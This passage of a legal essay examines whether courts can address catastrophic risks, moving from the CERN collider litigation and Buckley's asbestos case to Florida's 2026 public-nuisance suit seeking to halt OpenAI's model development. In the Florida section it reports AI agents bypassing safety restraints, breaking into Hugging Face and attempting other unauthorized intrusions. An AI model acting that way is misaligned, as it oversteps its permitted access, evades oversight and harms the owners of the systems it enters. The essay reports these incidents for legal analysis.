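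The judge would also look for mistakes in the work itself. One safety paper on the Long Island collider put an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the chance of catastrophe under one set of assumptions, and called this a comfortable margin. After the physicist Adrian Kent criticized the paper, a revised version lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and dropped the claim about what risk was acceptable.

Johnson also points to group pressure and self-interest. He describes a talk at which the CERN theorist John Ellis asked who in the audience believed that microscopic black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. All five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in its theory division, and Giddings was due to take up a visiting position at CERN. Johnson remarked that a drug company that vouched for its own product in this way would face an enormous scandal. In *Judicial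 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) added that Ellis had later called the outcome of the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

This method suits courts, since judges and juries often have to decide how far to trust an expert they cannot fully follow. But bias only makes an assurance less reliable. It doesn't make the danger real, and Johnson's history is somewhat unfair to CERN. He lists the evaporation argument as abandoned, although the 2008 paper kept it as the first of its three safety arguments. His list also does not include the argument that Ellis said the reviews always came back to, which is that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at high energies for billions of years. It would take about a million such colliders to match the number of those collisions, according to a safety brochure from KIT, a German research university. The argument has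 a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates flies off at great speed, while a collider's products might linger. White dwarfs help to close the gap because they are dense enough to trap fast-moving products. Johnson took no position on whether to stop the collider. He wanted a judge to decide after hearing witnesses and reading CERN's internal documents.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A second reason to distrust a safety review applies even if its authors are careful and impartial. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

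*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Suppose the report's figure, *P(X | A)*, is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the first. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

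A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One safety paper on the Long Island collider put the risk from strangelets below 1 in 500 million a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

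They applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow about a 1 in 6.5 million chance of disaster. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, a flaw would have to carry less than a 0.15 percent chance of disaster to stay within that limit. Nobody had shown that it did, so they wanted more analysis before the collider went ahead.

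One objection is that an error might equally mean that the risk is lower than reported, but a figure of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Another is that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can describe a plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Like the German ruling, their reply requires some conceivable link between the act and the disaster. It also shows that the argument would have helped Wagner little. The argument might have raised the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million, but only by relying on a guess about what would happen if the physicists were wrong, and he would still have had to convince a judge that the threat was credible.

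### From colliders to AI

Someone suing over AI would have a stronger case than Wagner in several respects. CERN's safety group had published a review that found "no basis for any concerns", whereas AI executives say that their technology could destroy humanity. The cosmic-ray argument also has no equivalent for AI, because powerful AI systems have not existed harmlessly in nature for billions of years. The claimed probabilities of disaster are also much larger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on how to treat warnings of disaster, uses as its model the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. It notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so nobody can dismiss them as scaremongering about a minuscule chance of an enormous loss.

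With probabilities of that size, the chance of a flawed argument matters less. If an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and a judge sees a 50 percent chance that the estimate is worthless and the true risk is zero, the judge should still put the risk at 5 percent. Even a judge who was 99 percent sure that the estimate was worthless should put it at 1 in 1,000. Unlike the collider figure, however, a 10 percent estimate could be lowered substantially, and a developer's lawyers would argue that it should be.

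The argument becomes strong again if the developer gives its own tiny estimate of the risk. Suppose a company claims that a model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5 percent chance that its analysis is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000.

In other respects, the collider's opponents had an easier case to explain. Both sides used physics to predict the result of a known event, the collision of protons at a given energy. The German complainant could even name an energy level that she considered safe. No comparable theory predicts what an AI model will do once it reaches a certain size, so estimates of the danger rest on experts' judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that risk managers constantly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical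 trials to rely on either. That is a good reason for a company or a regulator to act on a warning, but it helps a plaintiff less, because a plaintiff has to prove that the threat is credible. Johnson's test of theory also works against the plaintiff, because a theory that is too new cannot support a confident prediction of disaster any more than it can support an assurance of safety.

Under the German standard, AI falls between the collider and nuclear power. The BVerfG distinguished the collider from its earlier reactor cases, in which everyone agreed that lethal radioactivity existed and disagreed only about whether engineers could control it. The danger from AI is less certain than that from radioactivity, but many experts and the developers themselves take it seriously, so a complainant might well meet the requirements that the woman in Zurich failed to meet. The complainant would still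 be suing the state, not the developer, and the judges would leave the government wide discretion over how to respond.

Johnson also noticed that part of the case for the collider's safety depended on physics that the collider might be the first to test. AI developers have a similar problem, since they often learn what a model can do only by training it. A judge who requires proof of danger beforehand may therefore be asking for evidence that only the dangerous act can produce. The best substitute would be the company's internal documents, which might show whether its staff doubted the safety tests and who had an interest in the results. But a plaintiff can usually demand these only after the case has survived a motion to dismiss, and Wagner's case did not survive one.

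## Exposure without illness: Metro-North v. Buckley and medical monitoring

Without standing rules, courts would hear a plaintiff who feared an AI catastrophe, but the plaintiff would still have to prove a tort. Negligence requires an injury, and judges have tested that requirement most often in cases about toxic substances, which can cause disease decades after the negligent act. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). The plaintiff lost even though the defendant had admitted negligence, the poison was well known, and experts had estimated the risk. Standing played no part in the decision.

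Michael Buckley repaired pipes in the steam tunnels of Grand Central Terminal, where he spent about an hour of each working day from 1985 to 1988 removing insulation that contained asbestos. He and his colleagues got so covered in white dust that they became known as "the snowmen of Grand Central". His employer, Metro-North, did not tell them of the danger until 1987, when Buckley attended a class on asbestos and began to fear cancer. His regular checkups had found nothing wrong, but one of his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at 1 to 5 percent, and another at 1 to 3 percent, even after allowing for his 15 years of smoking.

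Buckley sued under the Federal Employers' Liability Act for damages for his emotional distress and the cost of future checkups. The Act lets railroad workers recover for an "injury" caused by their employer's negligence. Judges interpret that word largely by looking at state tort law, so the case is a good guide to the general rule.

### Damages for fear

Under an earlier ruling, a railroad worker could recover for distress alone only if the employer's negligence had caused a "physical impact" on him or put him in immediate risk of physical harm. An appeals court thought three years of exposure to asbestos dust counted as an impact. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for seven justices, disagreed. The precedents involved events such as car crashes and train collisions, in which the contact injured the plaintiff immediately or could have. Contact with a substance that might cause a disease much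 later did not count, so Buckley could recover for his fear only if he developed symptoms.

Breyer also had practical reasons. A court would have to decide whether someone whose risk of death had risen from, say, 23 to 28 percent was genuinely and reasonably distressed, and the evidence would often be poor. Buckley had kept smoking and had not transferred to other work. By one estimate, 21 million Americans had come into contact with asbestos at work, so liability could become unlimited and unpredictable, and payments to healthy people might leave less money for those who later fell ill. Breyer admitted that the Court could not answer these questions, but he thought they supported the existing rule.

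The worry about money would apply to an AI disaster that killed a million people, because a developer that had already paid millions of frightened people would have less left for the victims. It would not apply to extinction, which would leave no one to compensate. But Breyer's concern about the number of claimants is far more serious for AI than it was for asbestos, because everyone alive could claim to be at risk.

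Six years later, in another railroad case, the Court allowed damages for fear of cancer by five votes to four. Kinnaird (2003), in *Fear-of-Cancer Claims After Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers*, explains that the plaintiffs already had asbestosis, a lung disease. Like Buckley, they feared a future cancer, but they could recover for that fear because they were already ill.

### The cost of checkups

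Buckley's other claim was for medical monitoring, which means tests to catch a disease early. He asked for $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200. Breyer compared this with the average of roughly $12,500 that a group representing asbestos manufacturers had been paying to settle claims by people injured by asbestos.

The majority refused to award the cost of monitoring as a lump sum, partly because it would be hard to work out which tests Buckley needed only because of the asbestos. His own expert conceded that the American Cancer Society recommended one of them, colon cancer screening, regardless of asbestos exposure. The plaintiff might also keep the money if an insurer or employer paid for the tests. State courts that allowed such claims had often suggested a judge-supervised fund to pay for the tests. Breyer left open whether railroad workers could have a more limited remedy of that kind.

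Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that Buckley should get nothing for distress, but only because he had not shown that it was severe. She would have let him claim for monitoring. In her view the expense was itself the injury, because the railroad's carelessness had left him needing tests that he would not otherwise have needed. She relied on a federal appeals court's test, which requires a healthy plaintiff to prove four things through expert testimony:

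- The defendant negligently exposed the plaintiff to a significant amount of a proven hazardous substance.
- The exposure significantly increased the plaintiff's risk of a serious latent disease.
- A reasonable doctor would prescribe different tests from those the plaintiff would have needed without the exposure.
- Tests exist that make it possible and beneficial to detect and treat the disease early.

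### How the states divide

*Buckley* interpreted a federal statute, so states remained free to decide the question themselves. The Supreme Court of New Jersey had already done so in 1987 in *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, which is unrelated to the railroad case of the same name. Pollutants from a town landfill had leached into the well water of 339 residents. According to ELR's *Ayers v. Jackson, Township of* (1987), the court upheld damages for their diminished quality of life and for annual medical surveillance. But even this ruling, one of the most favorable to healthy plaintiffs, refused damages for the increased risk of disease itself, which the residents had not quantified. The court also required court-supervised funds in future cases, as Harden noted in *Remedies* (1989).

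New Hampshire does not go that far. In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain Performance Plastics Corporation* (2023), a federal judge asked the Supreme Court of New Hampshire whether people wrongfully exposed to a toxic substance could make the polluter pay for medical tests. The court answered that they could not if they had no present physical injury. *Risk of Injury is Not an Injury* (2023), a summary by the law firm MG+M, quotes the court's explanation that a possibility of injury can make an act negligent but cannot "give rise to a cause of action". Likewise, the careless driver at the empty crossroads is negligent but not liable, because he has injured no one.

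Most rulings since then have, like New Hampshire's, rejected monitoring claims by healthy people. Before *Brown*, the American Tort Reform Association's *American Law Institute Risks Overstepping Boundaries with Proposed Restatements* counted roughly a third of the states as allowing such claims, at least as many as refusing them, and the rest as unclear. Even the association, which lobbies for business, saw no clear trend at the time. Delaware's highest court refused such a claim in 2023, and a Colorado appeals court did so in 2025. Yeary (2025), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, counted Colorado as the fifth state in a row to refuse.

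The Colorado decision especially weakens the hope that state courts will be more welcoming than federal ones. In the Colorado Court of Appeals' *Smith v. Terumo BCT, Inc.* (2025), people living near a plant in Lakewood, outside Denver, sued to make its owner pay for medical tests because the plant had emitted ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas used to sterilize medical equipment. Their proposed class excluded anyone already diagnosed with cancer from the gas. The court held that the neighbors lacked standing, even in state court, because they had no injury. It quoted an earlier Colorado ruling that nobody can bring "a tort claim for future death, future physical injury, or future property damage". The Denver resident who feared extinction would have to overcome that rule after giving up on federal court and suing in state court. The Colorado Supreme Court (2026) declined to review the case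 in August, although one justice would have heard it.

Georgia's highest court left the question open the same month, in a case about a chemical fire that led to an evacuation order for more than 17,000 people. It held that plaintiffs must first allege an injury that the law recognizes. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) explains that this injury need not be physical. It can be an invasion of property rights or, at the start of a case, a harm that is sufficiently "imminent and substantial" and not merely remote. The Supreme Court used much the same phrase for injunctions in *TransUnion*.

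Some states still let healthy plaintiffs sue for medical monitoring. When Vermont passed a law allowing these claims, Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring for Alleged Exposure* listed eleven other jurisdictions whose courts allowed them, including California and Pennsylvania. Minnesota has since recognized them by statute too, according to *Bridging the Gap*. In 2023 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence many judges, considered a rule that would make defendants pay for monitoring "even absent manifestation of present bodily harm", as the Federalist Society's *ALI to Vote on No-Injury Medical Monitoring Proposal* reported. Its members approved the volume that covers monitoring in May 2025, according to the institute's *Torts* (2025). The states remain divided, but recent appellate rulings lean heavily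 against these claims.

### Whether risk is an injury

Criminal law punishes attempted murder even if the victim never notices. Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, argue that tort law has no equivalent. In their account, negligence law imposes a duty to take care not to injure people, not a duty to avoid creating risks, so someone who creates a risk but injures nobody has not wronged anyone in the sense negligence law recognizes. They see tort law as a way for victims to hold wrongdoers to account, and they concede that anyone who thinks tort law's purpose is to deter will find it hard to explain why there are no incomplete torts.

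Their theory can still accommodate medical monitoring. They treat it as equitable relief, like an injunction, in which a judge orders the defendant to fund medical care before the tort is complete. This would explain why courts prefer supervised funds to lump sums.

Other scholars, including Claire Finkelstein in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), think that risk is itself a harm. This view has some intuitive appeal, since most people would pay a good deal to avoid a 5 percent chance of a fatal cancer, and a person forced to bear that chance seems worse off. But if Buckley lived to 90 in good health, it would be hard to say what he had lost beyond his peace of mind and the cost of the tests. If he did get cancer, a court would have to avoid compensating him twice, once for the risk and again for the disease.

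Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, avoid this difficulty by accepting that risk is not harm and proposing to abolish the harm requirement, so that anyone exposed to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk could sue. They argue that the exposure wrongs that person whatever happens next, and that waiting for an injury makes little sense if the aim is to prevent one. A court could then grant an injunction, punitive damages or damages based on the size of the risk. They use Buckley as their main example, and write that he could not have obtained an injunction even while he was being exposed. That seems too strong, because in the Kentucky mine case a federal appeals court was willing to protect trains from a landslide that had not happened.

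Damages based on risk would do a lot to solve the judgment-proof problem. The developer in the earlier example would owe the full expected loss of $1 billion a year. It could afford that, but would rather spend $200 million a year on the precaution that removed the risk. The same reasoning applies to extinction, because the developer would have to pay while everyone was still alive.

However, a court would have to settle on a probability, and AI experts disagree widely about it. If their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, the yearly bill could be $1 million by one estimate and $1 billion by another. A judge who managed such a scheme would in effect be setting a tax. Even the larger sum would come to only about $3 for each of some 340 million Americans, probably less than the cost of handling each claim.

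Goldberg and Zipursky describe what courts do more accurately, and Adar and Perry themselves call the harm requirement an almost universal convention. But the convention is easiest to defend when the victim can sue later. Buckley could have recovered damages if he had developed cancer. Nobody could recover damages for extinction, so requiring people to wait for injury would leave them without a remedy.

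### Paying for precautions against AI

The closest AI equivalent of medical monitoring would be a claim for the cost of precautions. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that makes it much easier to break into computer networks or design a dangerous virus. In response, a hospital replaces its vulnerable equipment and hires more security staff, and a company that makes DNA to order begins screening short sequences that it used to let through. Neither has suffered an attack, but both want the developer to repay what they spent.

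The developer could afford to pay such claims, unlike a claim for the catastrophe itself. If 6,000 hospitals each proved $500,000 in extra costs, the total would be $3 billion. Power companies, water utilities and banks might bring similar claims. Ordinary people could not bring one over the risk of extinction, because nothing they can buy would protect them from it, just as a patient cannot claim the cost of monitoring if no useful test exists.

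Causation would be hardest to prove. Hospitals already need protection from ordinary ransomware, and DNA companies had reasons to screen orders before AI could design anything. Each plaintiff would have to separate the cost this model added from what it would have spent anyway. Buckley's expert had the same problem with colon cancer screening. Each would also have to show that the danger came from this developer's model and not a rival's, whereas Buckley was exposed by one employer in one set of tunnels. If several models of similar ability came out within a few months, a hospital would probably have needed the same equipment without any one of them. The developer would also blame the criminals who posed the actual threat.

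The injury rule would be an obstacle even if the hospital could prove all this. The Colorado neighbors argued that paying for tests was an economic injury, and the Colorado Court of Appeals replied that they had "blurred the line between establishing injury and damages". A plaintiff must show an injury before it can recover the expenses that follow. The argument would do no better in federal court, since the *Clapper* majority refused to let people gain standing by spending money to guard against a speculative harm.

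The hospital would have a stronger claim if an AI system had entered its network, even without damaging anything. It could then argue that the intrusion had invaded its property, one of the injuries that Georgia's highest court said could suffice. The cost of searching for stolen passwords or hidden programs would resemble the cost of testing a patient who had inhaled asbestos, and the hospital might be able to identify the responsible system from the access logs. But it could recover only the cost of precautions that this intrusion had made necessary, not the cost of protecting itself against every other model that might attack it.

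## Public nuisance: Florida's attempt to halt OpenAI's model development

A state can sue to end a public nuisance without an injury of its own, whereas healthy people who sue over a toxic exposure usually lose because they have not been injured. The state acts for the public, and it can ask a judge to remove a danger before it hurts anyone. In September 2026 Florida used this power to ask a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party had approved.

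### A wrong to the public

The usual definition of a public nuisance, from the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, is "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". Common rights include the use of a highway and clean water in a river. The institute's commentary contrasts them with rights that each person holds individually, such as the right not to be assaulted, defrauded or negligently injured.

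An interference can be unreasonable because it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, or because a statute or regulation forbids it. It can also be unreasonable if it is continuing or has lasting effects, and the defendant knows or should know that its effects are significant. It need not have injured anybody. One of the institute's examples is storing explosives in the middle of a city, which threatens public safety even if nothing explodes. Public nuisance therefore suits an unrealized risk better than negligence does. A frontier developer whose model endangered a city's water supply might be interfering with a common right even before the supply was disrupted.

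A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it caused them a different kind of harm than it caused everyone else. An English judge illustrated this special-injury rule in the 1530s with a trench dug across a highway. Travelers who go around the trench cannot sue, but a rider who falls into it at night can. The rule spares the defendant thousands of suits over one blocked road and leaves public officials to address the inconvenience everyone shares.

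For the Denver resident who fears extinction, this rule is harsher than the federal standing test. A widely shared injury can still be an injury in fact under Article III, but here the fact that everyone shares it counts against her. She could reply that, according to the institute's commentary, bodily injury normally differs in kind from what the rest of the public suffers. That makes sense for the rider, whose neighbors got home safely, but not for a death that everyone suffers together. The rule is also an obstacle for the advocacy groups that have sued five AI companies, partly for public nuisance.

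The rule does not apply to the state, because public nuisance began as a crime. An attorney general who sues to end a nuisance is much like a prosecutor, who does not have to be the victim. Florida even lets an ordinary citizen sue in the state's name to stop certain nuisances.

The traditional remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance. A court can order the defendant to clear the road or clean the river, or to pay for someone else to do it. Unlike damages, which compensate people for past losses, abatement money pays to fix a continuing problem. If the harm hasn't happened yet, there may be nothing to clean up, so the state asks for an injunction.

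### How likely and how grave

The best-known injunction against a threatened nuisance comes from *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1981. SCA had permits from the state's environmental agency to run a chemical waste landfill, which lay partly inside the village and above an abandoned coal mine. The drums its workers buried in trenches held toxic waste, including PCBs, industrial chemicals that can cause cancer. Villagers complained of dust and smells, but they feared a disaster most.

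Their experts testified that the old mine would subside and let the chemicals escape, and that some of them might react with one another and explode. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the site, dig up the waste and take it away. SCA appealed, arguing among other things that the harm was too speculative. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order. It agreed that a threatened harm must be "highly probable", not uncertain or contingent, but it found that the experts' testimony met this test and wrote that a court "does not have to wait for it to happen".

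Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test too strict. In his view, the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a court should require before forbidding the activity. Germany's constitutional court said something similar about the collider in 2010.

The two tests can lead to opposite rulings on AI. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will cause a disaster that kills all of Florida's roughly 23 million people. The expected toll is 23,000 deaths, far more than a leaking landfill would be likely to cause. The judge could forbid the model under Ryan's test but not under the majority's, because a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance is not highly probable. But Ryan wrote only for himself, and Florida's courts have generally refused to grant injunctions merely to calm a fear of future injury.

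Another difference between the landfill case and an AI case favors developers. SCA had already buried the waste, so the Illinois justices could say that the nuisance existed and that only the damage lay in the future. A court would have less basis for saying that about a model OpenAI has not yet trained.

### Ten counts in Highlands County

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County. The Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. The first four allege violations of a state consumer protection law against unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The next five are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud, and the last is for public nuisance.

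The state alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made minors addicted to it. It blamed the chatbot for several deaths in Florida. The state raised extinction in its defective design claim, alleging that the defendants knew ChatGPT could cause harm, including "according to them" the end of humanity, and released it anyway. The complaint's next paragraph began "More immediately" and returned to self-harm, violence and effects on teenagers.

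Florida defined public nuisance more broadly than the Restatement does, as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". It said that OpenAI should have known that ChatGPT would encourage self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and it asked for money and for an order that would also "halt the threat of future harm". The state could thus ask a judge to prevent future harm without relying on a future catastrophe alone. If it proves that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, it will have shown an ordinary injury, but such deaths are weak evidence that a later model will wipe out humanity.

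OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2. One of the consumer protection counts relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires websites to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. OpenAI argued that this count brought the whole case within federal jurisdiction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT...* Florida called the move "preposterous" because its complaint had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. In September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

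Being in state court mattered for the catastrophe argument as well as for the choice of jury. Article III's standing requirement does not apply in the Highlands County court, but in federal court Florida would have had to meet it to seek an injunction against a future disaster. Unlike Massachusetts in its climate case, Florida could not have shown that some of the damage had already happened.

### Broken restraints and a request to stop

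Between the complaint and the case's return, Florida gained a different kind of evidence from the behavior of OpenAI's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a report on the breach in August. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the breach was one of several incidents in which, by the company's own account, its models had bypassed safety restraints while completing tasks.

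On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would last until the case is decided. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy. OpenAI would also have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Florida also objected that the chatbot uses first-person language and prolongs conversations to keep people engaged.

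The state's lawyers no longer treated catastrophe as a side issue. In the motion, quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), they called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and said it could destroy civilization. They credited "the grace of the Almighty" with keeping OpenAI's agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid so far.

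Besides the Hugging Face breach, Florida cited an attack on RubyGems, a service for programmers, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. It also cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior by models. But Walker and Lotz noted that the incidents varied in severity and that most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

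The rest of the state's evidence consisted of warnings from people in the industry. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board that month, he said he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". OpenAI's essay "An Alien Mind" and an open letter signed by 1,300 AI industry employees both called for enforced slowdowns of frontier development if necessary. Florida's lawyers argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed the injunction and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

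Christiano spoke of the near term, so his statement helps Florida show imminence more than a general warning that AI could someday end humanity. But he described a "meaningful risk", and *Wilsonville* required the harm to be highly probable. Someone who supports an enforced slowdown also may not want a Florida judge to impose one on a single company while its rivals continue.

The break-ins are stronger evidence for a narrower conclusion. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly broken into other people's systems, or tried to, so a judge could reasonably find it highly probable that they would do so again. Florida would still have to show that such intrusions interfere with a common right, which would be easier to show for a government health site or a power grid than for a private company's servers. The obvious remedy would be to restrict what the agents can reach on the internet, so to justify stopping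 the development of new models, Florida would need to show that lesser restrictions would fail. The Illinois villagers could justify closing the landfill because their experts had testified that the waste could not safely stay where it was.

A plaintiff seeking a temporary injunction in Florida must normally show that it is substantially likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce laws that protect the public. But the state must still show that it is likely to win, so the doubts about its nuisance claim matter.

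### The pause in training

OpenAI paused training on its most capable models before Florida filed its motion. The pause was public by September 27, a day before the filing, so the motion cannot have caused it. OpenAI said it would resume only when it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements", changes meant to make models act as their developers intend.

It is unclear whether the pause has ended. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), but the company may have trained it before the pause. As of early December 2026, no ruling on Florida's motion had been reported.

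OpenAI can argue that there is no emergency because it has already paused the most dangerous work. Florida can respond that OpenAI paused voluntarily and could resume at any time, which courts often accept as a reason not to dismiss a case. The two sides seem close on whether training should wait for better safeguards, but they disagree about who should decide when the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI kept that decision for itself, while Florida wants to give it to a third party.

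### OpenAI's answer

In response to the motion, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that people want to know AI is being developed safely and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that OpenAI was committed to working with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

OpenAI has given fuller legal arguments in private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs include a victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It has also relied on the First Amendment,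 a defense the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A spokesman said earlier that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

These are serious defenses to the claims about conversations. If a gunman could have found the same facts in a library, it is hard to prove that ChatGPT caused the deaths, and a court that ordered a chatbot to stop giving factual answers would have to consider free speech. The defenses are weaker for the break-ins, because an agent that enters someone else's computer is doing more than supplying information, and OpenAI cannot blame an outside criminal for what its own agent did. OpenAI's better argument there is that Florida has asked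 for far more than the incidents justify.

### The opioid rulings

A harder problem for Florida is that public nuisance may not cover this kind of business. States and counties have tried for decades to use it against makers of lead paint, guns, opioids and other harmful products, with mixed results. Two recent opioid rulings went against them.

Oklahoma sued Johnson & Johnson for its part in the state's addiction crisis, and in 2019 a trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million toward abatement. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021. It gave three main reasons:

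- **No common right.** Making and selling a product rarely violates a right that the public holds in common. People harmed by a drug have suffered individual injuries, for which product liability law already gives a remedy.
- **No control.** The company could not control how doctors prescribed its drugs, or how patients used them, once it had sold them.
- **No limit.** A manufacturer could be liable indefinitely for a social problem, whatever its share in causing it. Johnson & Johnson had sold about 3 percent of the prescription opioids in the state.

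The Oklahoma justices wrote that their court had used public nuisance for "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems". A defendant could easily quote that sentence against a state that asks a county court to supervise AI development.

The first reason also applies well to Florida's claims about suicide and addiction, since a teenager harmed by a chatbot suffers an individual injury. It applies less well to a disabled power grid or a poisoned water supply, which would affect the public as a whole. Florida's allegation about such disasters therefore fits the traditional idea of public nuisance better than its claims about suicide and addiction do, although those claims are much easier to prove.

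The point about control helps Florida more clearly. A drug company loses control of its pills when it sells them, but people use ChatGPT through OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can change, restrict or turn off the chatbot at any time. It has even more control over a model it has not released. A developer that published a model for anyone to download would be closer to Johnson & Johnson's position.

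In December 2024, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the state's product liability law had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of a product, even if the plaintiff wanted only abatement. The question arose after a federal judge ordered three pharmacy chains, CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, to pay two Ohio counties about $650 million to abate the opioid crisis there. On appeal, federal judges asked the state court whether Ohio law still allowed such claims. The ruling interprets an Ohio statute and does not bind Florida, but any legislature could pass a similar law if AI developers persuaded it to.

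These rulings are awkward for both sides in Florida. The state says ChatGPT is a product because its claims for defective design and failure to warn depend on that, but this gives a judge a reason to follow the Oklahoma ruling. OpenAI says in the shooting cases that ChatGPT is not a product. If that is right, OpenAI will have a harder time relying on rulings that keep products out of nuisance law.

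Florida has an unfavorable precedent of its own. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers and asked for an order that would have made them redesign their weapons. In 2001 a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit, which it described as an attempt to regulate firearms "through the medium of the judiciary". Florida's trial judges must follow this decision unless another Florida appeals court has disagreed with it. Uthmeier's lawyers can distinguish the case because the gun makers, like Johnson & Johnson, had no control over what buyers did, and because the attorney general has statutory powers that the county lacked. But the demand that OpenAI build its models differently still resembles the county's demand that gun makers redesign their weapons.

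Still, courts have not given up on public nuisance. Opioid companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle suits, many of which included nuisance claims. In August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million abatement order against Meta, on top of a $375 million penalty from a jury, as Tom's Hardware reported. New Mexico had also kept its case out of federal court. Its success suggests that a state can use public nuisance against a technology company, at least over harm that has already happened. An order to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened would go considerably further.

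### What a county judge could order

Even if Florida proves a nuisance, someone has to decide what the injunction should require. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difficulty in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states had sued five of the country's largest power companies over climate change, asking a federal judge to cap each company's carbon dioxide emissions and lower the cap every year. The justices ruled unanimously against the states because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate those emissions, which displaced the judge-made federal law of nuisance whether or not the agency had used that power.

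That holding does not defeat Florida's suit, which relies on state law. The Supreme Court left open whether the states in the climate case could sue under state law. Congress also has not given any agency comparable power over frontier AI, and Walker and Lotz said the federal government had declined to enact guardrails. If Congress regulated AI development, OpenAI could argue that the federal statute overrode state nuisance law, but it would have to show that Congress intended to override state law or that the two laws conflicted.

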